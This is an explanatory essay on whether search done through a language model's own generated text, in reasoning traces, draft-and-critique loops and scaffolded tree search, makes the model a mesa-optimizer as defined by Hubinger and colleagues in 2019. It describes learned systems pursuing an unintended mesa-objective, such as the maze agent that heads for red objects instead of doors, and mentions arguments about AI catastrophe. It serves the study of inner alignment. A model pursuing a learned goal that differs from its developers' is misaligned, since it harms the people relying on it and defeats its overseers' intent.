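# Search Carried Out in a Language Model's Generated Text, and Whether It Counts as Mesa-Optimization

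## What a mesa-optimizer is, and how a language model generates text

In AI safety research, mesa-optimization occurs when a training process, which is itself a search for a program that does well, produces a program that also searches. The trained program selects its outputs by its own criterion, which may differ from the one its developers used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined and defined the term. The paper deals mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as game-playing agents do.

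Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, raise a case that the 2019 paper did not discuss. Their text can contain a plan, an objection to it and then a better plan, spread over thousands of words, which looks like a search. Whether this makes the model a mesa-optimizer depends on the wording of the definition and on how the model generates text, and few people have argued the question directly.

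### The 2019 definition

Developers train a neural network by choosing an objective function and a learning algorithm, rather than by writing its program line by line. The objective function is a formula that scores how well the network does, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to raise the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and the objective function the *base objective*. The base optimizer is usually gradient descent, which changes the numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. The procedure that the trained network carries out is the *learned algorithm*, which may be just a large collection of rules of thumb. If the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*. Hubinger and colleagues took "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer is one level below the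 base optimizer that produced it.

Whether a learned model is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The search space is the set of options under consideration. The definition lists outputs, policies, plans and strategies, "or similar", so nearly any set of options qualifies. Gradient descent meets this clause because it searches the possible values of a network's parameters, and so does a planner that compares routes. The definition sets no minimum number of options and does not require the search to find the best one. A search that looks at three plans and picks the least bad would pass, so this is the easiest clause for a language model to meet.

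An optimizer's objective is the criterion it uses to rank options. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a mesa-optimizer's objective the *mesa-objective*. No programmer writes it; training favours whichever criterion happened to give good results on the training tasks. The paper's example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for a door, or it may navigate skilfully to a red object that isn't a door. In the second case, the agent has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, which is the danger the paper's terms are meant to describe.

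The remaining terms are "internally" and "within the system". The search has to be part of what the system computes, and the objective has to exist inside the system as something the search uses. Being able to describe the system *as if* it had a goal is not enough. In their glossary, Hubinger and colleagues write "internally-represented" and drop "explicitly", so they probably had no particular format in mind for the objective. Both versions require the search and the objective to be inside the system.

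A program's labels do not determine its objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger about a hypothetical maze program with a variable named "my_utility" that stands for the longest path. Its function "my_maximizer" minimizes because of a programming mistake, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that someone who could see the variable names but not the implementation would be badly misled. The same mistake is possible with language models, whose text often contains sentences that state a goal. Such a sentence might be the criterion used to select among options, or it might have no more influence on the choice than the variable name has on the program's path.

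### The bottle cap

Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, on "what algorithm it is physically implementing", and cannot be determined from its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, runs no optimization algorithm, even though it keeps water in a bottle so reliably that, judged by results alone, it looks like a device for maximizing retained water. Its designer searched among possible tools, and the cap was the result. Similarly, training optimized image classifiers for low error, but the networks do not, in general, optimize anything themselves.

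*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term *behavioral objective* for the goal that an observer would infer from a system's behavior. Arguably everything has one, even a brick. A bottle cap's behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which it does perfectly, but describing it this way gives no information about the cap. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, is a more useful example. The agents plainly behaved as if they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed on the AXRP podcast that they were largely a collection of heuristics without a coherent internal objective, and that training had selected those heuristics because they won games. He also said that it is difficult to speculate about what goes on inside such systems.

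Hubinger defines mesa-optimizers by their internals because two models can behave identically on every training example, one by searching and the other by rules of thumb, and then behave differently in a new situation. Which of the two a developer gets depends on the kind of mechanism that training tends to produce, and researchers can't ask how simple a mechanism is, or how easily gradient descent would find it, without first specifying the mechanism. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers could say very little about the insides of networks, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger accepted both premises. The drawback of his definition became clear later in the same conversation, when Filan asked how often the networks people train are mesa-optimizers and Hubinger replied that he had no idea, though he guessed that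 most were not.

The 2019 paper also has a toy model of when training would favour a searcher. It measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose the base optimizer has *P* bits to spend, the environment contains *N* situations that each need a distinct policy, and it costs *f(x)* bits to produce a learned algorithm that can do *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation. The remaining *P* − *f(x)* bits spread over all *N* situations, so each situation receives

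(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

and training should settle on the *x* that makes this largest. To see how it behaves, take some invented numbers: *P* is 1,000, and 20 bits of searching cost 100 to build. With two situations, each gets 500 bits without search and 470 with it. With a hundred situations the figures are 10 and 29. Variety favours search, because the searcher can spend all its effort on the situation in front of it while the training process has to divide its own. The authors concede that the model makes many questionable assumptions. Its useful part is the split between optimization done during training and optimization done at run time, when the finished system is at work. A language model's run time is the writing of text.

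The paper describes a mesa-optimizer as "simply a neural network that is implementing some optimization process", not an emergent subagent inside the network. It also says there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that the lack of a formal specification of optimization makes it harder to check networks for it. Hubinger still called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in 2021. The paper therefore doesn't claim enough precision for its definition to support an argument that rests entirely on the word "internally".

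### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusted, billions of them in a large model, and they do not change while the model generates text. Running the network on a text produces *activations*, temporary numbers that depend on the text. A *forward pass* is one run of the network, which takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

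Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe what happens inside a pass in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which combines and enriches the information at a single position. In their example, "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Layers there combine the two names and retrieve from the weights the fact that this person plays basketball. A second attention head carries the fact to the position of "plays", where the network assigns "basketball" a high probability. In this example the network retrieves a fact without comparing alternatives, though the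 layout of a pass doesn't rule out comparison.

A forward pass ends with a list of probabilities for the next token. A small program outside the network, the *sampler*, then picks one token, typically by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The sampler is ordinary code, not a product of gradient descent. The program appends the chosen token to the *context*, which is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the network runs again on the longer context. If the sampler picked "basketball", the next pass would start from "Michael Jordan plays basketball" and might give a high probability to a full stop or "for". This cycle is the *sampling loop*. The network, sampler and context produce a thousand-token answer together over about a thousand cycles, with the same weights each time.

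Each turn of the loop visibly passes the chosen token to the next, but activations carry over as well. At every position, each attention head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. The network caches these pairs. At a later token, it forms a query, compares it with the stored keys, and retrieves each value in proportion to how well its key matches. For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links feeding into the prediction at token 101, each carrying 128 numbers.

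They use this count against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who had argued that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass with the next, and that this is too little to support a persisting mind. The count shows that a later pass draws on far more than the words, but the extra material still depends on them. The context and the weights determine the cache, so a fresh copy of the network would rebuild the same cache from the same text. Whatever the model writes at one step therefore reaches later steps both as readable text and as activations that a person cannot read.

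### The network and its characters

Generated text usually has a speaker, called a *character*, such as an assistant answering questions or a figure in a story. The 2022 "simulators" framework treated models as able to play a wide range of characters. In that picture, the network is more like a law of nature than an agent, because it governs how every character behaves but has none of their aims. For example, the same weights can write both players in a story about a chess match, each trying to beat the other. Those goals belong to the players, who exist only until the story ends.

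Beckmann and Butlin report that this picture now looks too loose for assistants. After the initial text-prediction training, developers train the model further and add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. Together these shape one default character, the helpful assistant, and by default the model works by predicting what that character would do. Experiments suggest that characters also have a basis inside the network. When researchers trained models further on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, the models shifted into a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated settings. Other work found directions in activation space that correspond to a persona's dispositions. The network and the character are still separate in a weaker sense, since prompts can change a model's behaviour radically.

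The two authors ask which entity, if any, might be a mind, and they distinguish several candidates. The model is the function that the architecture and weights define. The virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. The thread is a conversation that continues even when the provider switches models partway through, and the persona may span many conversations. Although mesa-optimization is a different topic, anyone who asks whether "the system" is searching has to choose from much the same list.

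The warning about subagents counts against calling the character the mesa-optimizer, even though the character appears to be planning, because the 2019 account applies the label to the neural network. A remark of Hubinger's on AXRP suggests how one network might still account for many planners. Filan asked whether a person who plans to play Go, and then plans moves within the game, is an optimizer inside an optimizer. Hubinger said probably not, because someone who reuses the same machinery is one optimizer with different objectives at different times. By that reasoning, a network that generates plans for a thousand characters could be a single mesa-optimizer with a thousand temporary objectives, as long as the network does the searching.

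### What "internally" leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues published their definition in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. In their examples, it is easy to tell what happens inside the agent and what happens outside it. A maze agent computes and then moves, so any comparison of routes before the move happens inside the agent. They comment on networks that store state between steps and on tree search that programmers hard-code into a system, but they do not consider a network that uses its own output, written in ordinary words, as its workspace.

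Each token a language model generates is an output of one forward pass and part of the input to the next. If a candidate plan enters the context at token 400 and an evaluation of it at token 600, any search between them has passed through the sampler and the text two hundred times, and the objective used in the evaluation may be a sentence in the prompt. The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires the search to be internal and the objective to lie within the system, but it does not specify whether the system includes text that a network writes and then reads.

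## How a search runs through generated text, step by step

Hubinger and colleagues based their definition on "search" but did not break a search into steps. NicholasKees and janus (2022) tried to do so in *Searching for Search*, though they warned that they were still confused about the subject. They looked for what familiar examples have in common. Most people would agree that A*, a route-finding algorithm, is a search, and so is Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to explore sequences of moves. Evolution by natural selection and gradient descent are disputed. Broadly, all of these generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine what they consider next.

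A process can lack any one of these parts. A program that prints random itineraries doesn't judge them, and a program that checks whether a submitted itinerary fits a budget doesn't generate any candidates. A program that scores a hundred random itineraries and returns the best one is borderline, because the scores determine which itinerary it returns but not which ones it tries, though it would probably still meet the 2019 definition.

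NicholasKees and janus measure optimization in bits, as the 2019 toy model does. Finding one solution among 2^*N* candidates takes *N* bits. They suggest starting any investigation by asking where the bits come from.

### The sampling loop as a formula

Let *c*ₜ be the context after *t* generated tokens, and let *p*(*y* | *c*ₜ) be the probability that the network gives to token *y* as the next one. Each turn of the sampling loop does two things:

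draw *y*ₜ₊₁ from *p*( · | *c*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ followed by *y*ₜ₊₁

Neither line proposes a plan, judges one or returns to an earlier one. The loop only adds tokens, so any search that runs through it has to depend on how *p* changes with the context. Suppose the context contains a plan followed by the verdict "too much". If the verdict lowers the probability that the network gives to the same plan and raises the probability of a different one, the verdict has affected which plan comes next. If the next plan would have been just as likely without the verdict, the verdict had no effect.

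The sampler can also do some of the selecting. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, lists the common rules for picking a token and describes them as an implicit search policy over tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, top-k sampling draws from the *k* most likely, and beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the ones with the highest probability. Beam search comes close to meeting the whole description of a search, but programmers wrote it, and its criterion is how probable the text is. The most probable itinerary may not be the best one. The search that matters for mesa-optimization is over plans, which take several tokens each to write.

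### A travel planner with three stops

Suppose a prompt sets up a travel-planner character with a budget of 5 and three possible stops. Stop A costs 4 and is worth 5 to the traveller, B costs 3 and is worth 4, and C costs 2 and is worth 3. The planner's job is to find the most valuable set of stops that the budget allows. The model writes:

"A: value 5. A and C: cost 6, too much. B and C: cost 5, value 7. Take B and C."

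There are eight possible sets of stops, including the empty one. Five fit the budget: no stops, A alone, B alone, C alone, and B with C. B with C is worth the most, at 7, so the planner has found the best answer. The text takes about thirty tokens, and each piece of it depends on something earlier.

| Text | What it computes | What the network must read to write it |
|---|---|---|
| "A: value 5." | A candidate and its score | A's value in the prompt |
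| "A and C:" | A new candidate, made by adding a stop | The candidate A, and the list of stops |
| "cost 6," | The candidate's cost | The costs 4 and 2 in the prompt |
| "too much." | A check | The 6 just written, and the budget |
| "B and C:" | A revision that drops A, keeps C and adds B | The verdict "too much", and the candidates already tried |
| "cost 5, value 7." | The new candidate's cost and score | The costs and values of B and C |
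| "Take B and C." | A comparison and a decision to stop | The 7 just written, the 5 from the first step, and the budget |

The number 5 appears in the context as the budget, as the value of A, and as the cost of B and C. The last step must compare 7 with the value of A, so the network has to retrieve that 5 and not one of the others.

The text never states that 7 is more than 5. If the network makes that comparison, it does so in its activations, in the pass that produces "B" after "Take" or slightly earlier. It might not make the comparison at all, since a network that followed the rule "take the last plan that fits" would write exactly the same words. The comparison and this rule would lead to different choices if the planner had considered B and C first and A last.

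*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a search that can be either explicit in the text or implicit. These include the current state, the goal, the queue of unexplored states, the order of exploration, backtracking, pruning (discarding unpromising branches), the check for success, and a heuristic that estimates how close a state is to the goal. Gandhi and colleagues studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and they wrote each attempt as a single string, dead ends included. They wrote out the states, the goal, the backtracking, the goal checks and the exploration choices, but left the heuristic, the values of states and the pruning implicit. The travel planner, by contrast, writes down costs and values but leaves the comparison and the choice of what to try next implicit.

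Measured in bits, the visible steps account for only about half of the selection. Picking one set of stops out of eight takes 3 bits. The text names only three sets, and choosing one of three takes about 1.6 bits. The other 1.4 bits come from whatever made the network write those three and leave out the other five. Some omissions are easy to justify, since B alone and C alone are obviously worse than B with C. Others, such as A with B, would need a check that the text doesn't contain.

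A planner could also write, "A leaves 1, and nothing costs 1, so A can only go alone." That sentence rules out A with B, A with C, and all three stops without naming any of those combinations. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search this way, over a problem's constraints rather than its solutions, and that such a search may never list a complete candidate. A text can therefore contain a search without listing plans and their scores.

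They also expect a general-purpose search to be *retargetable*, meaning that its target is an input rather than a fixed part of the procedure. The planner's target is an input because it is written in the prompt. If the prompt gave a budget of 6 instead of 5, the step "A and C: cost 6" would pass the check, and the best answer would change to A and C, with a value of 8.

### One continuous trace

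The planner's text is a short *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, formalize a trace as a sequence of states. A state is the question plus the steps written so far, and an action is the next step, which is appended to the context. They note that this would become a tree search if the model could also abandon an unfinished attempt and return to any earlier state that looked promising.

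A single trace can do these things only in words. When the planner writes "too much" and moves on to B and C, the rejected plan remains in the context as input to every later pass. Xiang and colleagues call this semantic backtracking, because the text returns to an earlier point in the argument while the token sequence continues to grow. The annotation instructions in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) use four labels for the steps of a trace: Propose, Deduce, Verify and Backtrack. "A and C" is a Propose because it turns to a new angle, "cost 6" is a Deduce because it works out a consequence of the step before, and "too much" is a Backtrack because it rejects the current branch. None of the labels fits "Take B and C" well, because none is for choosing between finished candidates.

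Leaving failures in the context changes what the model tries next. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models this formally, assuming that at any point on a correct path the network writes a correct next step with probability at least γ. If a solution takes *d* steps, one attempt then succeeds with probability at least γ^*d*. If γ is one half and the solution takes three steps, this lower bound is one in eight. A model that starts again from the bare question has the same odds every time, and may propose A and C again. In a continuous trace, the earlier failures alter the distribution that the next attempt comes from. A tree search that prunes its failures loses this effect.

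A written-out search can be very long. Gandhi and colleagues kept Countdown to four input numbers partly because a search with five could run to 60,000 tokens. Xiang and colleagues examined traces from three early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on one mathematics problem. All three traces repeated steps and contained jumps in logic. The R1 trace contained many passages of self-evaluation, and the Gemini trace included a mistaken check after which the model returned to the start. These patterns resemble the record of a tree search, but Xiang and colleagues say they are not claiming that the models carry out tree search when answering. They hypothesize that the models' training data included examples of search.

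A continuous trace also has to end, and *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the points where it could. The paper defines an *answer proposal* as a sentence that contains an answer and after which the model could plausibly commit and finish within a couple of sentences. Traces alternate between blocks of computation and answer proposals. After any proposal but the last, the model typically starts a new block by saying that it will check or revise. "B and C: cost 5, value 7" is an answer proposal. The model could have continued with "Let me check A and B", but the network's probabilities and the sampler's draw produced "Take" instead. Apart from a token limit, no outside program determines when the planner stops looking at options.

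### A draft, a criticism and a rewrite

Developers can split the same work into separate calls to the model. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model in three roles, with a different prompt for each. In the first call, the model writes a draft. In the second, the model receives the question and the draft and writes feedback. In the third, it receives the question, all earlier drafts and all earlier feedback, and it writes a new draft. Ordinary code repeats the second and third calls until a stopping condition holds. With *M* for the model, *x* for the question, *y*ₜ for the draft and *f*ₜ for the feedback on it, the cycle is

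*f*ₜ = *M*(feedback prompt, *x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(rewrite prompt, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

For the travel planner, the first draft might be "A and C". The feedback might be "This costs 6, which is over the budget of 5; replace A with B", and the rewrite would be "B and C". Madaan and colleagues prompt for feedback like this, which names a particular fault and remedy. The process stops either after a fixed number of rounds or on a signal that the code extracts from the feedback, such as a score. In their experiments, the limit was four rounds.

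Each draft usually replaces the one before it, and the code returns the latest draft without choosing the best of them all. Madaan and colleagues found that quality could fall as well as rise on tasks with several criteria, and for those tasks they had the model produce numerical scores to help select an output.

Sharon classifies this method as *iterative repair*, which is search over complete solutions. It works like hill-climbing, in which a program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. In the travel example, a first draft of "A" is a local optimum. Adding B or C breaks the budget, swapping A for B lowers the value from 5 to 4, and swapping A for C lowers it to 3, although B and C together are worth 7. A language model isn't limited to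 single changes, and its feedback might propose replacing the whole plan. But it would have to generate that alternative in response to a draft that appears to be fine.

The quality of the evaluation limits how well the search works, and the same weights produce both the draft and the criticism. Madaan and colleagues report that on mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

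### A tree search run by other code

A *scaffold*, which is ordinary code around a model, can keep several plans under consideration at once. The best-known example is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which divides a solution into steps called *thoughts*, each a few words, an equation or a paragraph, depending on the task. A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce varied alternatives and large enough for it to judge how promising each one is. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too big to generate coherently.

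From each partial solution, the scaffold asks the model for several possible next thoughts. It can sample them independently or ask for a list, and a list helps to avoid duplicates when the options are short. The scaffold then asks the model to evaluate the results, either by rating each one separately (from 1 to 10, say, or as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible") or by comparing them and voting for one. A standard search algorithm uses these evaluations. In breadth-first search, the scaffold keeps the *b* best partial solutions at each level and extends only those. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the rating falls below a threshold, then backs up. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search with *b* set to 5 on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with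 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

On the travel problem, the scaffold would first ask the model for first stops and get A, B and C. It would then ask the model to estimate the best total each could lead to. Good estimates would be 5, 7 and 7, so a scaffold that keeps two partial plans would keep B and C. At the next level it would get "B, then C" and "C, then B", along with some plans that exceed the budget. If the model had instead rated each plan by its value so far, the ratings would be 5, 4 and 3. A scaffold that kept only the best plan would keep A, and no second stop would then fit the budget. The code follows its selection rule correctly in both cases, and the model's estimates determine whether it finds the answer.

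Sharon restates Tree of Thoughts in the vocabulary of classical search and points out that the search can repeat work. In his formalization, a state is the whole sequence of thoughts so far, so two sequences that lead to the same situation count as different states, and the search may explore both. For example, "B, then C" and "C, then B" are the same trip but different states. Detecting such duplicates is easy for a travel planner but remains an open problem for free text.

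Sharon's main distinction is between a *search agent* and the language model. The search agent is the program that keeps the list of open partial solutions, called the *frontier*, and chooses which one to extend. It calls the model to suggest next thoughts and, often, to estimate how promising they are. The model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent has to send the full sequence of thoughts every time. Sharon also separates estimating how promising a partial solution is from testing whether a finished one is correct, two tasks that Yao and colleagues tend to merge.

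He illustrates the division of labour with a block-stacking problem in which the goal is to get block C on top of block B. After two moves, B is on A and C is on the table. The model suggests three next moves. A validity check discards one of them, picking up A, because B is on top of it. The agent scores the other two by adding the number of moves made to an estimate of the moves remaining. Putting C on B scores 3 + 0 and putting B on the table scores about 3 + 1, so the agent chooses to put C on B. An external simulator then confirms that the plan reaches the goal.

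Code could also supply the estimate of what remains. For a three-stop trip, a short program could calculate it exactly. However, Sharon surveyed a dozen setups from the literature and found none that computed its estimate from an explicit model of the problem. Any estimates came from something fitted to data, such as the language model's ratings or a separately trained network. The setups used programs and simulators only to check finished answers.

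### A controller that steers the trace

An outside program can also intervene in a single continuous trace. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that reasoning models often begin a step with a word that sets its direction. "Wait" tends to introduce a check, and "alternatively" a new approach. They call these words *operators*. Their controller pauses generation at each blank line, which it treats as the end of a step. It then tries each operator from a short fixed list by appending it to the text and running the network one step ahead.

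Two small trained components score the results. One estimates how likely each operator is to lead to a correct answer. It is a single layer that reads the network's final activations, and Ling and colleagues trained it to imitate the choices of a larger model. The other reads the activations after the trial word and estimates what fraction of the solution is complete. The score for an operator *o* is

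*S*(*o*) = potential(*o*) + λ × progress(*o*)

where λ sets how much weight the controller gives to brevity. The controller turns the scores into probabilities and draws one operator at random, so that a higher score makes a word likelier without guaranteeing it. If "So", "Then" and "Wait" had scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the draw at the standard setting would pick them about 49%, 33% and 18% of the time. The model then resumes writing after the chosen word.

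Suppose the controller pauses after "A and C: cost 6, too much." It may choose "So", and the model may continue with "So B and C". Or it may choose "Wait", and the model may recheck that 4 plus 2 is 6. The controller chooses among ways of starting the next sentence, and its objective is a correct and short solution in general. It has no access to the value of any trip and doesn't compare A with B and C. The controller therefore runs a search over opening words, while a separate search over trips takes place in the trace.

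The controller's evaluations also affect the text only through the word it picks. A person reading the transcript would see "So" and couldn't tell that the program had also evaluated "Wait". In the Self-Refine method, by contrast, the model writes out its criticism, and later calls receive that text as input.

### Where each arrangement keeps its parts

The same five parts of a search appear in all four arrangements, but in different places.

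| | Candidate generator | Evaluator | Memory | Selection rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trace | The network, through the sampler | The network, partly in written checks and partly in activations | The context | The network's probabilities for what comes next | The network ends the trace, or a token limit does |
| Draft and rewrite (Madaan and colleagues) | The network, with prompts for drafting and rewriting | The same network, with a feedback prompt | Earlier drafts and feedback, which code pastes into each prompt | The newest draft usually replaces the last | Code, by a count of rounds or a signal in the feedback |
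| Tree search (Yao and colleagues) | The network, with a prompt for next thoughts | Usually the same network, with a rating or voting prompt | A data structure in the scaffold | Code keeps the best-rated branches | Code, by a depth limit or a test of the answer |
| Steered trace (Ling and colleagues) | A fixed list of opening words; the network writes the rest of each step | Two small trained layers that read the network's activations | The context | The controller's weighted random draw | The network ends the trace, or a limit on steps or tokens does |

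The network supplies the generator more consistently than any other part of the search. The means of selection varies the most, from the network's own probabilities in a continuous trace to a line of ordinary code in Tree of Thoughts. Gandhi and colleagues call methods like Tree of Thoughts *extrinsic* because a fixed outside algorithm sets the strategy. They contrast these methods with an *intrinsic* policy, in which the model controls its own exploration. A steered trace is partly extrinsic and partly intrinsic.

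These arrangements can also be combined. A scaffold could call a reasoning model that writes a long trace on every call, so that each node of the outer tree contained its own search. The outer search would then be in the scaffold, and the inner searches would be in the traces.

### Three boundaries around "the system"

There are at least three reasonable places to draw the edge of the system that the 2019 definition refers to.

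The narrowest boundary encloses a single forward pass, which takes all the text so far as input and produces probabilities for the next token. The planner's own candidates are then input, just like the prices in the prompt. If a person had typed "A: value 5. A and C: cost 6, too much. B and C: cost 5, value 7. Take", the next pass would perform the same computation as if the model had written those words. A pass can add 4 and 2, check 6 against 5, or compare 7 with 5. It would contain a whole search only if the network weighed several sets of stops in its activations before writing the next word. That is possible for a problem this small, but we can't tell from the text alone whether it happens. NicholasKees and janus point out that the number of layers puts a hard cap on how many steps in a row a transformer can take for one prediction.

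A wider boundary contains the network's run over the whole sequence, including all thirty or so passes and the cached activations that connect them, and leaves out the sampler. The candidate in the first sentence and the comparison in the last are then part of one computation. But that computation depends on the sampler at every step, because the network outputs probabilities for the next token and the sampler picks the one the network receives as input. With greedy decoding, the probabilities already determine the choice. With random sampling, it could be chance that the planner's second idea was "A and C" rather than "B and C", but the network would still have determined how likely each one was and how the chosen one was used afterwards.

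The whole-sequence boundary suits a continuous trace better than it suits a scaffold. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes and rates steps in separate calls, each with its own sequence, and the list of surviving branches exists only in the code, so no sequence contains the entire search. Madaan and colleagues' method is an intermediate case, because the final rewriting call receives every earlier draft and criticism as input, although the model generated them in other calls. The two scoring layers in Ling and colleagues' method are hard to classify for a different reason. They are attached to the network and were produced by gradient descent, but in a separate round of training with a different objective.

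The widest boundary encloses the full loop of network, context, sampler, and any scaffold or controller. All four arrangements contain a complete search within it, but they differ in how much of that search training produced. For a continuous trace, programmers wrote only the sampler and the token limit. For Tree of Thoughts, they also wrote the memory, the selection rule and the stopping rule, which together make up most of the search algorithm as textbooks define it.

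Whether the planner's objective is inside the system also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The budget and the values of the stops are stated in the prompt, which a user or developer wrote. If the system is the full loop, it includes the context, so those statements are inside it. If the system is a single pass, they are input, and the objective is inside only if the network has represented it in its activations and uses it there to rank the options.

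## The view that search in the text is not internal to the model

If "the system" is a single forward pass, the travel planner's search happens outside it, and the written plan gives no reason to call the model a mesa-optimizer. The closest thing to a direct statement of this view is a remark in a comment thread. The rest of the case is a reconstruction from the 2019 paper and the simulators framework, which are mainly about other questions.

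### Optimizing verbally

The remark appears under *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The post is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who compares gradient descent to evolution. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans came to value sex for its own sake and then invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects trained networks to acquire equally unintended values and to pursue them with disastrous results once they are capable enough.

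The post's objection is that an optimization algorithm is a loop, which a transformer can't easily run within a single forward pass. The loop produces a candidate, scores it and repeats. Genes can easily give rise to loops, because the neurons they help to build fire repeatedly during a lifetime. A transformer uses each weight only once in a forward pass, so evaluating five plans in sequence in one pass would require five copies of the evaluator at different depths. The author thinks gradient descent is unlikely to build these copies, because it adjusts each weight as though the others were fixed, and an incomplete algorithm is of little use.

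A commenter noted that current models write long chains of thought over many forward passes to find a good output, and asked whether that wasn't a looping algorithm. The author agreed that it was a loop but said it differed from running an explicit optimization algorithm within one pass. The author later wrote that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can consider several possible actions, rank them and pick the best, but that it does so "verbally, i.e. not actually within its own weights".

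In the same comment, the author defines an explicit optimizer as the 2019 paper does, and calls Claude's verbal ranking "that kind of optimization". So the author accepts that there is a search, and denies only that it happens in the weights. The comment doesn't address whether a verbal search counts as "internal" or whether it makes Claude a mesa-optimizer.

"Within its own weights" is also too strict a test if taken literally. Weights don't change while a model runs, so no search takes place in them. Even a search completed in one pass would take place in the network's activations. Hubinger called the 2019 definition "very mechanistic" on the AXRP podcast, but it requires a system to be searching internally, and a running system includes more than its weights. The author probably meant that a search counts only if it fits inside one pass, as the earlier reply to the commenter suggests.

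That reading depends on an assumption, made in parentheses in the post, that a forward pass corresponds to a human lifetime. If it does, a thousand-token answer takes a thousand lifetimes, each leaving text for the next. But if a whole conversation corresponds to a lifetime, the network uses every weight a thousand times within one lifetime, much as a body keeps using its genes, and most of the contrast disappears. A footnote sets aside recurrent networks, which reuse their weights within a pass, and the author finds networks with loops somewhat scarier. A transformer writing text also reuses its weights, although its loop goes through sampled tokens.

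The commenter made a similar point about neurons. Only evolution has optimized how a single neuron fires, but the thoughts made up of many firings can be directed at eating delicious food, regardless of evolutionary fitness. A single firing contains no search, but Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as their main biological example of mesa-optimizers. So the lack of search in the smallest unit of a process doesn't show that the whole process lacks it. The comparison isn't perfect, because signals between neurons stay inside the brain, while a token leaves the network and passes through an ordinary program before it comes back.

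The post's opening note says that its author first thought an earlier paper, which found transformers carrying out something like gradient descent internally, had refuted the argument. The author later decided that the result was too narrow to do so. That dispute is about how much search fits inside a single forward pass, and the remark about verbal optimization doesn't depend on who is right.

### What training produced

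The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues supports the view better than the comment thread does. In the paper, the base optimizer has to *find* the model that does the optimizing, and a figure caption describes the learned algorithm as the part that "directly takes actions based on its input".

Training a language model produces only the function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A separate sampling step uses those probabilities to choose the token, and any plans written out and rejected in the text are part of the function's input. On this account, the search is done by the larger system that combines the function with the sampling step and the text, rather than by the function that training produced.

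Suppose a robot moves through a maze by keeping its left hand on the wall. It goes into dead ends, comes out again and tries the next corridor, and if all the walls are connected, it will eventually reach the exit. Someone watching from above would see it try options and abandon them. But the robot has no map, compares no routes and has no representation of the exit. Like the bottle cap described by Hubinger and colleagues, it reliably gets a result without running a search for it.

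On the view that written search is external, a language model is like a robot following rules through a maze, and the context is the maze. Writing "A and C: cost 6, too much" is like walking into a dead end. The network has learned that another set of stops tends to follow "too much", so it writes one, and this continues until it writes an acceptable plan. Each pass follows a rule, and the search exists only in the text the passes produce.

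The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a robot in a dead end has used battery power to get there, while a planner that writes "A and C" hasn't sent anyone anywhere. The planner describes a possible trip and evaluates it in later text, and the traveller goes only where the final answer says. Evaluating options before acting on them is what normally separates planning from trial and error, so the travel planner's text counts as planning. The robot also has no criterion for a good route, whereas the planner's choice changes when the prices do.

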